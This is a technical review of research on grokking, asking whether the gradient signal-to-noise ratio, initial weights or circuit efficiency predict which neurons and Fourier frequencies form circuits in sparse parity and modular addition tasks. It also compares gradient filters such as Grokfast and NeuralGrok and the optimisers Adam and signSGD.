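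In Barak and colleagues' experiments, the largest weight change rose clearly above what pure noise would produce while the loss was still flat. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones. This is good evidence that a signal accumulates during the plateau. However, this measure doesn't identify which weights carry the signal, and they didn't use it to forecast success times in new runs.

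They also found that for larger n, learning times grew faster than the original power law when the learning rate stayed fixed. They suggest that the weights drift before the network has seen enough examples to identify the relevant bits, and that this drift changes the population gradient. The square-root calculation would therefore underestimate learning times in such cases.

The signal on one layer can also depend on the layers after it. In one experiment by Barak and colleagues, the neurons squared their inputs, so a layer trained on its own received a population gradient of exactly zero for any parity of more than two bits. But when they trained all three layers together, every run learned parities of up to four bits within 20,000 steps. A ratio measured on an early layer alone would have wrongly predicted failure.

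### Which neurons form the circuit

These runs used new examples at every step. When Barak and colleagues reused a fixed training set instead, networks with too few examples failed to generalise, networks with plenty generalised almost immediately, and networks with an intermediate number grokked, meaning they generalised long after fitting the training set.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the parity of 3 bits in 40-bit inputs. They used 1,000 training examples, weight decay and five seeds. To find the neurons responsible for a network's predictions, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large share of the neurons. After grokking, 6 neurons were enough to keep the predictions the same in three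 runs, and 8 were enough in the other two.

These numbers suggest how the circuit works. Three bits have eight possible combinations, and a network can compute their parity with one neuron per combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. A four-neuron solution exists too, but none of their training runs produced it, so training did not simply select the smallest circuit.

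They then traced these neurons back through training. Until shortly before grokking, the neurons' average norm (the length of their weight vectors) was similar to that of the other neurons and of a random group of the same size. It then grew rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons shrank. The same pattern appeared with weaker weight decay and with a 4-bit parity.

Choosing neurons in hindsight usually exaggerates early differences, so the lack of any difference here is strong evidence against using norm as an early predictor. It is much weaker evidence against the signal-to-noise ratio, because a neuron's weights could shift substantially towards the relevant bits without changing its norm. For example, if all 40 incoming weights start at size 1, and the three relevant weights double while the other 37 shrink by 13%, the norm stays the same. Barak and colleagues saw relevant weights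 grow in this way during the plateau, though with fresh examples.

Alternatively, the final neurons may have had no early advantage of any kind and been selected only shortly before grokking. Merrill and colleagues did not record gradients, so their results fit either explanation.

A rough calculation for one ReLU neuron with equal weights on all 40 bits shows how weak the signal is in this setup. The neuron's bias determines how often it is active. The table compares the signal on a relevant weight with the sample noise from 1,000 training examples. Both are divided by the neuron's outgoing weight, which scales them equally.

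| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | Signal on a relevant weight | Sample noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.0016 | 0.0209 | 0.08 |
| 21% | 0.0060 | 0.0147 | 0.41 |
| 13% | 0.0062 | 0.0116 | 0.53 |
| 8% | 0.0053 | 0.0088 | 0.60 |
| 4% | 0.0039 | 0.0063 | 0.61 |

The sample noise is larger than the signal at every bias. Even with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.61, noise alone would give about 20 of the 37 irrelevant weights a gradient larger than the signal. This may be why the networks fit chance patterns in the training set first. But real initial weights are unequal, and a neuron that starts with large weights on the relevant bits has a stronger signal. Among 1,000 neurons, a few may start with a ratio above 1.

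### Width and lucky neurons

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) explain the benefits of width, the number of neurons in a layer, by viewing a wide network as a parallel search. Each neuron needs a different number of examples to find the relevant bits, depending on its initial Fourier gap. The luckiest neurons determine how many examples the whole network needs.

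The theory uses sparse initial weights, where each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest. For a parity of 4 bits out of 101, the earlier neuron with a weight of 1 on every bit needs about 3.1 million examples to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. A neuron that starts with a weight of 1 on only 11 bits, including all four relevant ones, has a signal about 34 times stronger and needs only about 2,700 examples. About one in 12,400 neurons with 11 nonzero weights covers all four relevant bits, so a network with 1,000 neurons has an 8% chance of containing at least one, while a network with 100,000 is almost certain to.

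Edelman and colleagues prove that this trade-off lets a wide network learn from fewer examples. They also prove that a network can succeed with a given probability on every parity only if the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples is at least roughly that probability times the number of possible subsets. This limit assumes that errors in the gradient can take the worst possible values within a fixed range.

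The experiments tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs, with inputs of 50 to 300 bits, 3 or 4 relevant bits, network widths from 10 to 100,000 and training sets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and learned in fewer steps. Sparse initial weights helped further, and two nonzero weights per neuron worked best in smaller tests. These results support the idea of lucky neurons, but they don't show whether the neurons with the best initial gaps were the ones that learned the parity, because this was not checked.

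Success rates sometimes fell, and learning times rose, when narrow networks received more data. This result is harder to explain because more data reduces sample noise, so a forecast based only on the initial ratio would be the opposite. The effect disappeared in wider networks.

Width helped much less in the experiments with fresh examples. Barak and colleagues trained networks of up to three million neurons on 3-bit parities and found that learning times levelled off as width increased. Extra width mainly reduced the number of very slow runs. Sample noise could explain the difference between the two studies. Even a neuron with a weak signal can eventually average out the noise if the data is always fresh, so a lucky neuron mainly saves time. On a fixed training set, a neuron whose signal is below the sample noise may never find the right bits, so whether the network learns at all can depend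 on having a lucky neuron.

The number of neurons may also be the wrong measure of width. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) defines effective width as roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate what the neurons compute, so a thousand near-copies count as one. For networks with nonnegative initial weights, the paper derives that effective width times the number of examples must reach about n^(k−1) before the target can be detected in the gradient. Doubling the number of examples, which halves the squared error in the gradient, therefore halves the effective width needed.

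Singh and colleagues tested this on the parity of 3 bits in inputs of n = 5 to 11 bits. The effective width, summed over all training steps, grew roughly as n², as predicted. But above a certain effective width, networks fitted the training data faster without generalising sooner. Singh and colleagues suggest that the output layer then fits the training set so quickly that little error remains to train the first layer. If so, a neuron could start with a high ratio of signal to noise and still lose its signal before forming a circuit.

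### Changing the neurons' activity and connections

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) repeated the parity setup of Merrill and colleagues with 20 runs per configuration and added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain. Two of them, homeostasis and structural plasticity, accounted for most of the improvement. Homeostasis raises the threshold of a neuron that is active on more than 12% of examples and lowers the threshold of one that is active on fewer. Structural plasticity keeps only the largest 35% of incoming weights active and reselects them every 10 epochs.

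| Mechanisms | Epoch of perfect training accuracy | Epoch of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 137 |
| Homeostasis only | not stated | 69 |
| Structural plasticity only | not stated | 43 |
| Both | 19 | 22 |
| All seven | 16 | 18 |

With both mechanisms, learning was about six times faster, but the circuit's size hardly changed. The final circuit had about 7 neurons on average, close to the 6 or 8 that Merrill and colleagues found.

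The signal-to-noise calculation for 40 bits suggests why homeostasis might help. Equal-weight neurons active on nearly half the inputs have a ratio of 0.08, while those active on about 13% have a ratio of 0.53. Moving neurons towards 12% activity could therefore strengthen their signal relative to sample noise. Structural plasticity might help by removing irrelevant inputs, which would lower n. Leon measured activity and connections but not gradients, so both explanations are untested.

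Leon's second task was noisy XOR, in which inputs of 40,000 numbers form four clusters and each class contains two opposite clusters. The network had 200 training examples, and each label had a 5% chance of being wrong. Without the added mechanisms, the network fitted all the training labels after 994 steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance for all 5,000 steps. With homeostasis alone, it reached perfect test accuracy after 2,571 steps.

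Without homeostasis, structural plasticity allowed all 12 configurations to reach 90% test accuracy, which none did with every connection active. With homeostasis, it delayed perfect accuracy in 16 of 17 configurations. Removing connections can remove noise but also useful signal, especially on a task where the relevant directions may involve many inputs. It is impossible to tell which effect dominated without gradient measurements.

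### What remains to be measured

The parity task determines which bits the circuit must use, but not which neurons will compute the parity. These experiments make it plausible that neurons with favorable initial weights do so, but no one has identified those neurons in advance. There is less evidence about the order in which neurons learn. Barak and colleagues saw neurons become sensitive to the relevant bits at different times, which sometimes made the error fall in steps, but they did not compare this order with earlier gradients.

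The evidence on speed is stronger. Initial weights explain much of the variation in speed between runs, and the label-error experiments suggest that noise adds to the delay. On robustness, Edelman and colleagues show that width and sparse initial weights make success more likely. The pruning experiments show that a few neurons can do the computation, but they do not show whether the circuit would survive damage or further training.

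The missing experiment would measure the signal-to-noise ratio on the three relevant incoming weights of each of the 1,000 neurons in the networks of Merrill and colleagues, before training and at regular intervals until grokking. Fresh examples are easy to generate, and about 350,000 would be enough to measure a signal of 0.006 to within about 10%. The experimenter would then predict which neurons will form the final circuit, using a rule chosen on other seeds. If the circuit has eight neurons, picking eight at random would yield an average of 0.06 correct neurons.

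The same measurements could show whether the signal-to-noise ratio or the signal size better predicts which neurons win. A neuron's outgoing weight affects the signal on its incoming weights but not the ratio, so the two predictors would often rank the neurons differently. The experimenter should also try to predict the winners from the initial weights on the three relevant bits, which requires no gradients.

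## Experiments on modular addition

Unlike sparse parity, modular addition can be solved using different sets of Fourier frequencies, so researchers can predict which frequencies a network will use and check the prediction after training.

### Adding on a circle

A neuron that squares its input can add two numbers as angles on the circle of frequency k. Suppose its weights on the numbers a and b are cos(2πka/p + φ) and cos(2πkb/p + φ), where φ is the phase. Squaring the sum of these weights produces a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. If the neuron's outgoing weights follow a wave with the same frequency and phase, the neuron contributes a score that peaks at the correct answer.

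Each neuron also produces unwanted terms that depend on its phase, but these mostly cancel across neurons with different phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the network uses every frequency equally and the phases are balanced, the only wrong answers that still have a raised score are 2a and 2b, which each score half as high as the correct sum.

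When p is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers on the circle, so every frequency works equally well. But a single frequency separates neighbouring points poorly. With p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994. Adding k = 8 widens the gap from 0.006 to 0.32, because a wrong answer that scores close to the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at the other. In networks of 128 neurons that He and colleagues built for p = 23, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two and almost zero with all 11.

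### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how training selects frequencies. Their network represented each number from 0 to 58 by an embedding, a list of 128 trainable weights, and passed two embeddings through two layers of 100 neurons. They trained it for 30,000 steps on 80% of all pairs, with strong weight decay. The embeddings started out random, so they contained all 29 frequencies in similar amounts. Usually only three to five frequencies remained by the end of training.

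They measured the size of each frequency by the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients in the embedding. They call this the frequency's signal, but it measures the weights, not the gradient. For each of 10 random embeddings, they trained the network 50 times, changing the other weights and the choice of training pairs each time. A frequency's initial size had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived.

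The effect is strong given how small the head start is. In a random embedding with 128 weights per number, the initial sizes typically vary by only about 9%, and the largest of the 29 is about 19% above average.

Two further experiments tested whether initial size causes survival. In one, Ding and colleagues enlarged or shrank one frequency in the initial embedding and left the rest unchanged. That frequency survived in nearly every run when it was much larger than the others and rarely when it was much smaller. In the other, they made two random frequencies large and shrank the rest to almost nothing. The larger of the two always survived, and the smaller survived more often the closer it was in size to the larger.

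Frequencies that grew more over a single step within the first four steps survived more often. A linear classifier using initial size and growth at step 4 separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will die out is right 83% to 90% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't report the share of survivors in the classifier's data, or whether they tested the classifier on new runs. The correlation and the experiments that changed initial sizes are better evidence.

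Early growth is also an imperfect measure of gradient signal because it includes the effect of weight decay. With the study's settings, decay alone removes about 1% of a frequency's squared size per step, so frequencies with greater size lose more in absolute terms. Nobody measured how much the gradients varied, so the results can't be used to test whether the signal-to-noise ratio would predict survival better than size and growth do.

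Initial size does not predict which frequencies revive. In the runs with two large frequencies, the network sometimes ended up using others that had started at almost zero. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues kept only the frequency that had become strongest in an earlier run and set the rest to zero. Several of those revived, and the network finished with four frequencies. It finished with only two when it started with the two strongest from the earlier run, but with at least three when it started with one or two random frequencies.

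The other layers may explain this revival. Their random weights still contain every frequency, so they can send a gradient to a frequency missing from the embedding. ReLU neurons can also pass activity from one frequency to its multiples. He and colleagues calculate that in a neuron with a single frequency, the gradient on the incoming weights at three times that frequency is about a ninth as strong. A gradient measurement could in principle detect a revival before the frequency has any noticeable size, an advantage over initial size, but Ding and colleagues did not test this.

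Ding and colleagues fitted equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the sizes of all the others, and found that some pairs helped each other grow while others competed. The number of surviving frequencies rose with embedding size and fell as weight decay increased from zero. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average when trained in the usual way with Adam and 9.3 under a different learning rule.

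### A race inside each neuron

He and colleagues explain frequency selection one neuron at a time. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on every pair of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron started with a mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with one. But their theory covers neurons that square their inputs and start with very small weights. While the weights are still small, each frequency in each neuron evolves independently.

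Let α be the size of a frequency in the neuron's incoming weights, β its size in the outgoing weights, and D the phase mismatch, which is zero when the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one. The sizes follow

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D.

As a frequency's amplitude grows, α²β sin D stays constant, so the phase mismatch D shrinks. A frequency with a larger amplitude therefore grows faster and corrects its phase faster. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the neuron's random initial weights determine which frequency dominates.

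Suppose frequency A starts with β = 0.010 and frequency B with β = 0.008, and that α is √2 times β in both. The equations preserve this ratio. B has no phase mismatch, so its β initially grows at a rate of 0.0029 and, on its own, would reach 0.1 after 2.50 units of time. The table shows how A compares with B at different values of A's phase mismatch.

| A's initial mismatch | A's initial growth rate | Time for A to reach 0.1 | First to reach 0.1 | Size of the other at that time |
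|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.0046 | 1.96 | A | 0.029 |
| 60° | 0.0023 | 2.14 | A | 0.038 |
| 90° | 0 | 2.42 | A | 0.074 |
| 120° | −0.0023 | 2.96 | B | 0.032 |

With no mismatch, A's 25% lead grows to a factor of 3.5. At 60° and 90°, A initially grows more slowly than B but still ends up larger. Ranking the two by initial gradient would give the wrong answer in these cases, as would ranking them by initial size at 120°. This may be why initial size and early growth were both informative in Ding and colleagues' experiments, although their network is more complicated.

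He and colleagues prove the narrower result that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability. They infer the combined effect of size and mismatch from the equations and simulations.

A neuron doesn't always settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) analyses a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on every pair without weight decay. For some initial weights, only one pair activates the neuron, and the gradient then lowers the neuron's input until it switches off permanently. Its weights stay spread evenly over all the frequencies. This happens with positive probability and without noise, so a dead neuron isn't necessarily evidence of stochastic collapse. However, one neuron can't solve the task, so the result is little guide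 to how often this happens in wide networks.

The race also tests a different question from the one Ding and colleagues studied. In the network with 512 neurons, each neuron kept one frequency, but the network as a whole kept all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a similarly even spread of frequencies across neurons on a more general version of the task. In such networks, predicting which frequencies appear is trivial, and the real test is predicting which one each neuron keeps. In the network of Ding and colleagues, all the neurons share one embedding, so the set of surviving frequencies is worth predicting.

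### Weight decay as a threshold

Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training data, whereas He and colleagues write the weights as waves from the outset. For a fixed first number a, the answer for each second number b is a + b, so changing a shifts the answers around the circle. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency. When a network with small weights is trained on every pair, the leading part of the gradient therefore splits into a separate set of equations for each frequency.

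Weight decay sets a minimum starting size for growth. In the simplest case, a frequency has the same size x in a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer, and its phases match. Its growth then follows

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where C is the strength of the signal and λ the strength of weight decay. The frequency grows only if x starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.01. A frequency that starts at 0.012 takes off after about 180 units of time, compared with 83 without decay, while one that starts at 0.008 shrinks to zero. If no frequency in a neuron starts above its threshold, the whole neuron fades.

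Label noise raises the threshold because it weakens the signal. Wang and colleagues show that replacing a share q of the labels with random answers multiplies the average signal by 1 − q. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the threshold in the example rises to 0.0133, so the frequency that started at 0.012 dies out because its signal can no longer overcome weight decay. Stochastic collapse would also remove this neuron if the noise were strong enough, but it is not the cause here.

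The experiments used networks of 2,000 neurons with p = 113, trained on 80% of the pairs with a tenth of the training labels replaced. The result depended strongly on weight decay.

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | nearly 100% |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | generalises well |
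| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

In these networks, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had most of their weight on a single frequency.

Wang and colleagues then measured how strongly the loss gradient pushed neurons to grow, comparing the 100 neurons most concentrated on one frequency with the 100 least concentrated. The growth was mainly in the concentrated neurons and came almost entirely from correctly labelled examples. This is close to a measurement of gradient signal on a subnetwork. But they chose neurons that already had a clear frequency, and correct labels outnumbered random ones nine to one. Comparing the effect per example, on neurons chosen in advance, would be more convincing.

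Their theory also bounds the sample noise. If a share ρ of all pairs is in the training set, the variance of the error in each gradient entry is at most proportional to

((1 − ρ) + q)/(ρp³).

The error is zero when the training set contains every pair and all the labels are correct. The bound on the error also depends on the size of the weights. For neurons with a nonzero slope at zero, halving small weights roughly halves the largest possible error but reduces the signal to about a quarter. Smaller initial weights could therefore lower the signal-to-noise ratio, even though they make the equations more accurate.

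Finally, Wang and colleagues used their simplified equations to predict which frequency would dominate each neuron. They started the equations and a real network of 50 neurons from the same weights, with p = 7, and trained the network on every pair. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those neurons. Random guessing among the three available frequencies would be right a third of the time. This is the best prediction of circuit identity in these studies, but it required simulating the whole competition between frequencies, and the network was tiny. Training on every pair also removed minibatch and sample noise, so the experiment tests only initial weights and signal as predictors.

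### The algorithm before grokking

A forecast is useful only if it comes before the circuit exists, and in modular addition the circuit may form long before the network starts to generalise. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the input pairs for addition modulo 97, and saved each network when it first reached 99% training accuracy. At that point, the networks got essentially none of the other pairs right.

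Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves that kept only the strongest frequency and its phases, with all neurons given waves of equal height. The rebuilt networks got 85% of the held-out pairs right, averaged over 15 seeds. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the information must have come from the trained networks. Swaroop also built ideal networks from scratch, which reached 80% accuracy with 128 neurons and 94% with 192. This comparison suggests that well over half of the 256 neurons already had roughly the right phases.

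Permanent errors in 30% of the training labels stopped the networks from using the circuit, but most of its parts still formed. The finished networks got only 0.4% of the held-out pairs right, while their rebuilt versions got 96%. Measuring only the finished networks' accuracy would have missed these parts.

When Swaroop kept the real wave heights and biases from the early checkpoints, accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%, depending on the label noise. The networks apparently learned the frequencies and phases before they learned the right balance between neurons.

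He et al. saw a similar sequence when they trained on 75% of the pairs with weight decay. By the end of memorisation, each neuron had begun to favour a single frequency but still contained many others. Weight decay then removed these extra frequencies while the dominant ones kept growing, and a slow final cleanup followed.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, describe a later and more sudden change than Swaroop does. They trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and measured how strongly its embedding concentrated on a few frequencies. Concentration stayed low during memorisation and rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. Both findings can be right, because a frequency can be the strongest in a neuron while holding only a small share of the neuron's weight. Swaroop's method could find such a frequency when a measure of concentration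 would not. The two studies also used different architectures.

### Grokking and lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task well on their own. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether such subnetworks generalise without the usual delay. They trained a network on 40% of the pairs with p = 67 until it grokked, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. The subnetwork generalised almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

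The speed-up depended on which weights the subnetwork kept. Smaller weights and fewer connections could not explain it, because full networks with the same initial weight norm didn't generalise faster, and neither did equally sparse subnetworks chosen by other pruning methods.

However, this choice came from a network that had already grokked. Subnetworks taken before epoch 25,000 didn't fully generalise, and were as accurate as the original network was when they were taken. This seems to conflict with Swaroop's finding that most of the algorithm is present much earlier. A likely reason is that Minegishi and colleagues selected weights by size, while Swaroop used only frequencies and phases. If the sizes settle last, a forecast based on weight size will work only late in training.

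### Choosing a circuit without minibatch noise

These experiments raise a serious objection to the signal-to-noise proposal. He and colleagues, Swaroop, and Memana all study training that uses the whole training set at every step, as do Wang and colleagues in their forecast. Such training has no minibatch noise, yet most neurons still settle on a frequency. When the training set also contains every pair and all labels are correct, there is no sample noise either. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore can't explain which frequency a neuron settles on in these runs, but the initial weights and the signal can.

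Sample noise could still influence the choice when some pairs are missing. The size of this effect is easy to estimate for a neuron that squares its input and starts with independent random weights for a, b and the answer. With correct labels, its ratio of signal to sample noise is

√(ρ/(2(1 − ρ))).

This gives 0.46 when the training set contains 30% of the pairs, the share Swaroop used, and 1.4 at 80%, the share Wang and colleagues used. The noise is about as large as the signal at the start, so it could change which of two closely matched frequencies wins. ReLU and GELU neurons have an extra source of noise because part of their response is linear, and the effects of that part cancel exactly only over the full set of pairs.

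Once the neuron follows a single frequency instead of a random mixture, the ratio becomes about (√p/2) × √(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is about 3 in Swaroop's setting and about 11 in Wang and colleagues' setting. The ratio would therefore rise as the circuit forms even if the initial weights had already determined which frequency would win. It would be evidence for the proposal only if it improved the forecast before the neuron began to concentrate on one frequency.

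Ding and colleagues do not report their minibatch size, so their runs may have contained both kinds of noise. Within each set of 50 runs, they changed both the training pairs and the initial weights of the later layers, so their results cannot separate the effect of sample noise from that of the initial weights. Repeating the runs while changing only the training pairs would separate them.

### Circuit efficiency

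In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain grokking without using gradient noise. They assume a network can solve the task with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning it produces larger output scores for the same weight norm. Since weight decay penalises large weights, training eventually favours the more efficient circuit.

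"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" proposes that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because there is more to store, while the efficiency of the generalising circuit stays the same. Suppose, for example, that to produce scores of a certain size, the generalising circuit needs a squared weight norm of 100 and the memorising circuit needs 0.1 per training example. With 500 examples, the memorising circuit needs 50 and is more efficient than the generalising circuit, but with 2,000 it needs 200 and is less efficient. The critical size, at which the two are equally efficient, is 1,000 examples.

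Varma and colleagues confirmed four new predictions of this theory. One was an effect they call ungrokking, in which a network that had generalised perfectly fell back to low accuracy on new data. Another was semi-grokking, in which a network generalised late and only partially.

Both the efficiency explanation and the signal-to-noise ratio predict that more training data will help, so an experiment that varies only the amount of data cannot distinguish them. Efficiency can predict whether a general circuit will replace memorisation, but not which general circuit will form, because all frequencies are equally good when p is prime. Unlike the ratio, efficiency also predicts that if a grokked network continues training on a dataset below the critical size, weight decay should eventually favour memorisation again, however strong the original signal was.

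| Experiment | Initial weights and signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | Circuit efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the minibatch size | Same frequencies win | Winners of close races may change | No prediction about frequencies |
| Change only which pairs are in the training set | Mostly the same frequencies win | Winners may change, especially with few pairs | No prediction about frequencies |
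| Train a grokked network further on far fewer pairs | No prediction about durability | No clear prediction about durability | Generalisation is lost below the critical size |

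## Experiments that alter the signal or the noise

If the signal-to-noise ratio causes circuits to form, then changing the signal or the noise should change which circuits form, or how fast. Several teams have made such changes, but most did so to speed up training and did not examine the circuits.

### Amplifying the slow part of the gradient

In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) treat each weight's gradients as a time series. Part of the series changes quickly, from one minibatch to the next, and part changes slowly. They hypothesise that the quick part leads to overfitting and the slow part to generalisation, so amplifying the slow part should make a network grok sooner.

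At each step, the method averages the last w gradients of a weight, multiplies the average by a constant λ, and adds the result to the current gradient:

ĝ(t) = g(t) + λ × (average of the last w gradients).

The optimiser then uses ĝ(t) in place of g(t). The best settings were w = 100 and λ = 5. Storing 100 gradients for every weight takes a lot of memory, so a second version keeps a single running average per weight,

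μ(t) = αμ(t−1) + (1 − α)g(t),

and adds λμ(t) to the gradient. With α = 0.98, this averages over roughly the last 50 steps.

The circuit weight in the worked example has a mean gradient of 0.01 and noise of 0.1. Averaging 100 gradients leaves the mean at 0.01 and cuts the noise to 0.01. Adding five times this average to the current gradient raises the signal to 0.06 but the noise only to about 0.12, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a single step rises from 0.1 to about 0.5.

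Over a long run, the filter doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise. Each gradient counts once in full, and 5/100 of it is also added to each of 100 steps, so it counts six times in total. Under plain SGD, the accumulated signal and the accumulated noise are therefore both six times as large as they would be without the filter. For slow changes, the filter acts like a learning rate six times as high, without making single steps much noisier.

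Lee and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer transformer that learned to multiply two numbers modulo 97, using Adam and minibatches of 512.

| Training | Steps to 95% accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 39,890 |
| Filter from the start | 2,940 |
| Filter from step 500, after memorisation | 1,920 |
| Slow part alone, from step 500 | did not converge |
| Filter from the start, weight decay 0.01 | 790 |
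| Running-average version, weight decay 0.005 | 910 |

The speed-up of more than 50 times is a reduction from 39,890 training steps to 790. The filter alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 14, and adding weight decay reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. The same weight decay without the filter made training unstable. Each step with the 100-gradient filter took 2.4 times as long, so training time fell by a factor of about 20. The running-average version of the filter added almost no time.

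The signal-to-noise proposal doesn't easily explain why training got worse with the slow part alone. In the worked example, keeping only the average would raise the signal-to-noise ratio of a single step to 1, twice the ratio with the full filter. One possible reason for the worse training is that an average of old gradients responds late to changes in the weights.

The slow part contains sample noise as well as signal. If half of all pairs were in the training set, as is usual for this task, 100 minibatches of 512 amount to about 11 passes over it. Minibatch noise nearly cancels over that many passes, but sample noise doesn't, so the filter also amplifies the pull towards memorising. This may be why the filter worked better when it was started after the network had fitted its training data.

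### A learned filter and a faster baseline

*NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains a second, much smaller network to alter the main network's gradient. The small network scores every gradient entry and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The method multiplies each entry by its weight and rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length. To train the small network, Zhou and colleagues held back one in 50 training examples. Every few steps, a copy of the main network takes a trial step with the altered gradient, and the method updates the small network to lower the copy's loss on the held-back examples.

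They compared this method with both versions of Grokfast and with standard training, all with a weight decay of 0.001.

| Task | Standard | Grokfast, 100-gradient average | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b (mod 97) | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b (mod 97) | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a × b (mod 97) | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b (mod 97) | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
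| ac + bd − e (mod 7) | failed | 8,853 | failed | 1,896 |

The entries are the numbers of steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy. On addition, both versions of Grokfast were slower than standard training. Lee and colleagues reported their speed-up on multiplication modulo 97, but standard training here needed only 1,280 steps on that task, compared with 39,890 in their experiment. The original speed-up therefore depended heavily on an unusually slow baseline. A small amount of weight decay probably explains much of the difference, though other settings may have differed too. Zhou and colleagues also found the running-average version unstable and sensitive to its settings.

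NeuralGrok was faster than standard training on every task, but it can't work by detecting consistent gradients. The small network takes one gradient entry at a time as input, with no record of earlier steps, so it treats a circuit weight and an irrelevant weight the same whenever their gradients match. It can only learn how much to favour entries of a given size and sign. Some of the gain came from fixing the gradient's length, since this change alone allowed standard training to learn the hardest task. The small network transferred poorly between tasks, even from addition to subtraction, which use the same Fourier frequencies.

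Other comparisons with Grokfast are also mixed. *GrokAlign* (2025) reports that on handwritten digits, Grokfast helped somewhat with a squared-error loss but not with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), adding Grokfast at its standard strength to another accelerator stopped all ten runs from grokking. At a tenth of that strength, five of the ten runs grokked, but no sooner than with the other accelerator alone.

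Methods that ignore how consistent gradients are over time can also speed up grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that rescales each gradient so that learning is equally fast in all its main directions, without using past gradients. Its success suggests that learning is slow in some useful directions because their signal is small, regardless of the noise. Faster grokking is therefore weak evidence that the signal-to-noise ratio in particular matters.

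### How Adam builds in the ratio

Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, already adjusts each weight's step according to signal and noise. It keeps a running average of the weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose the gradient has a steady mean m and standard deviation s. The average square is then m² + s², so the typical step is the learning rate times

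m/√(m² + s²).

Balles and Hennig (2017) point out in *Dissecting Adam* that this depends on the size of the gradient only through m/s, the ratio of its mean to its noise, so doubling both doesn't change it.

Sign-based updates behave almost identically. In the simplest version, signSGD, every weight moves by the same fixed amount at each step, in the direction given by the sign of its minibatch gradient. If the noise is normally distributed, the average movement is the learning rate times

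erf(m/(√2·s)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. This is the probability that the sign is right minus the probability that it is wrong. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, use this result to divide training with signSGD into phases. When m/s is above about 2.1, a weight moves as if there were no noise. When it is below about 1.4, the average movement is roughly 0.8 × m/s, so doubling the noise halves the speed.

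The choice of optimiser can reverse which of two weights grows faster.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient, m | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Noise, s | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, m/s | 2 | 0.1 |
| Average step, SGD | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average step, Adam | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Average step, signSGD | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Steps are in units of the learning rate, which is usually much smaller for Adam than for SGD, so they should be compared only within a row. Under SGD, weight B moves ten times as fast as weight A because its signal is ten times larger. Under Adam, weight A moves nine times as fast as weight B because its signal is more reliable. With signSGD, the sign of weight B's gradient is right only 54% of the time, so its steps nearly cancel.

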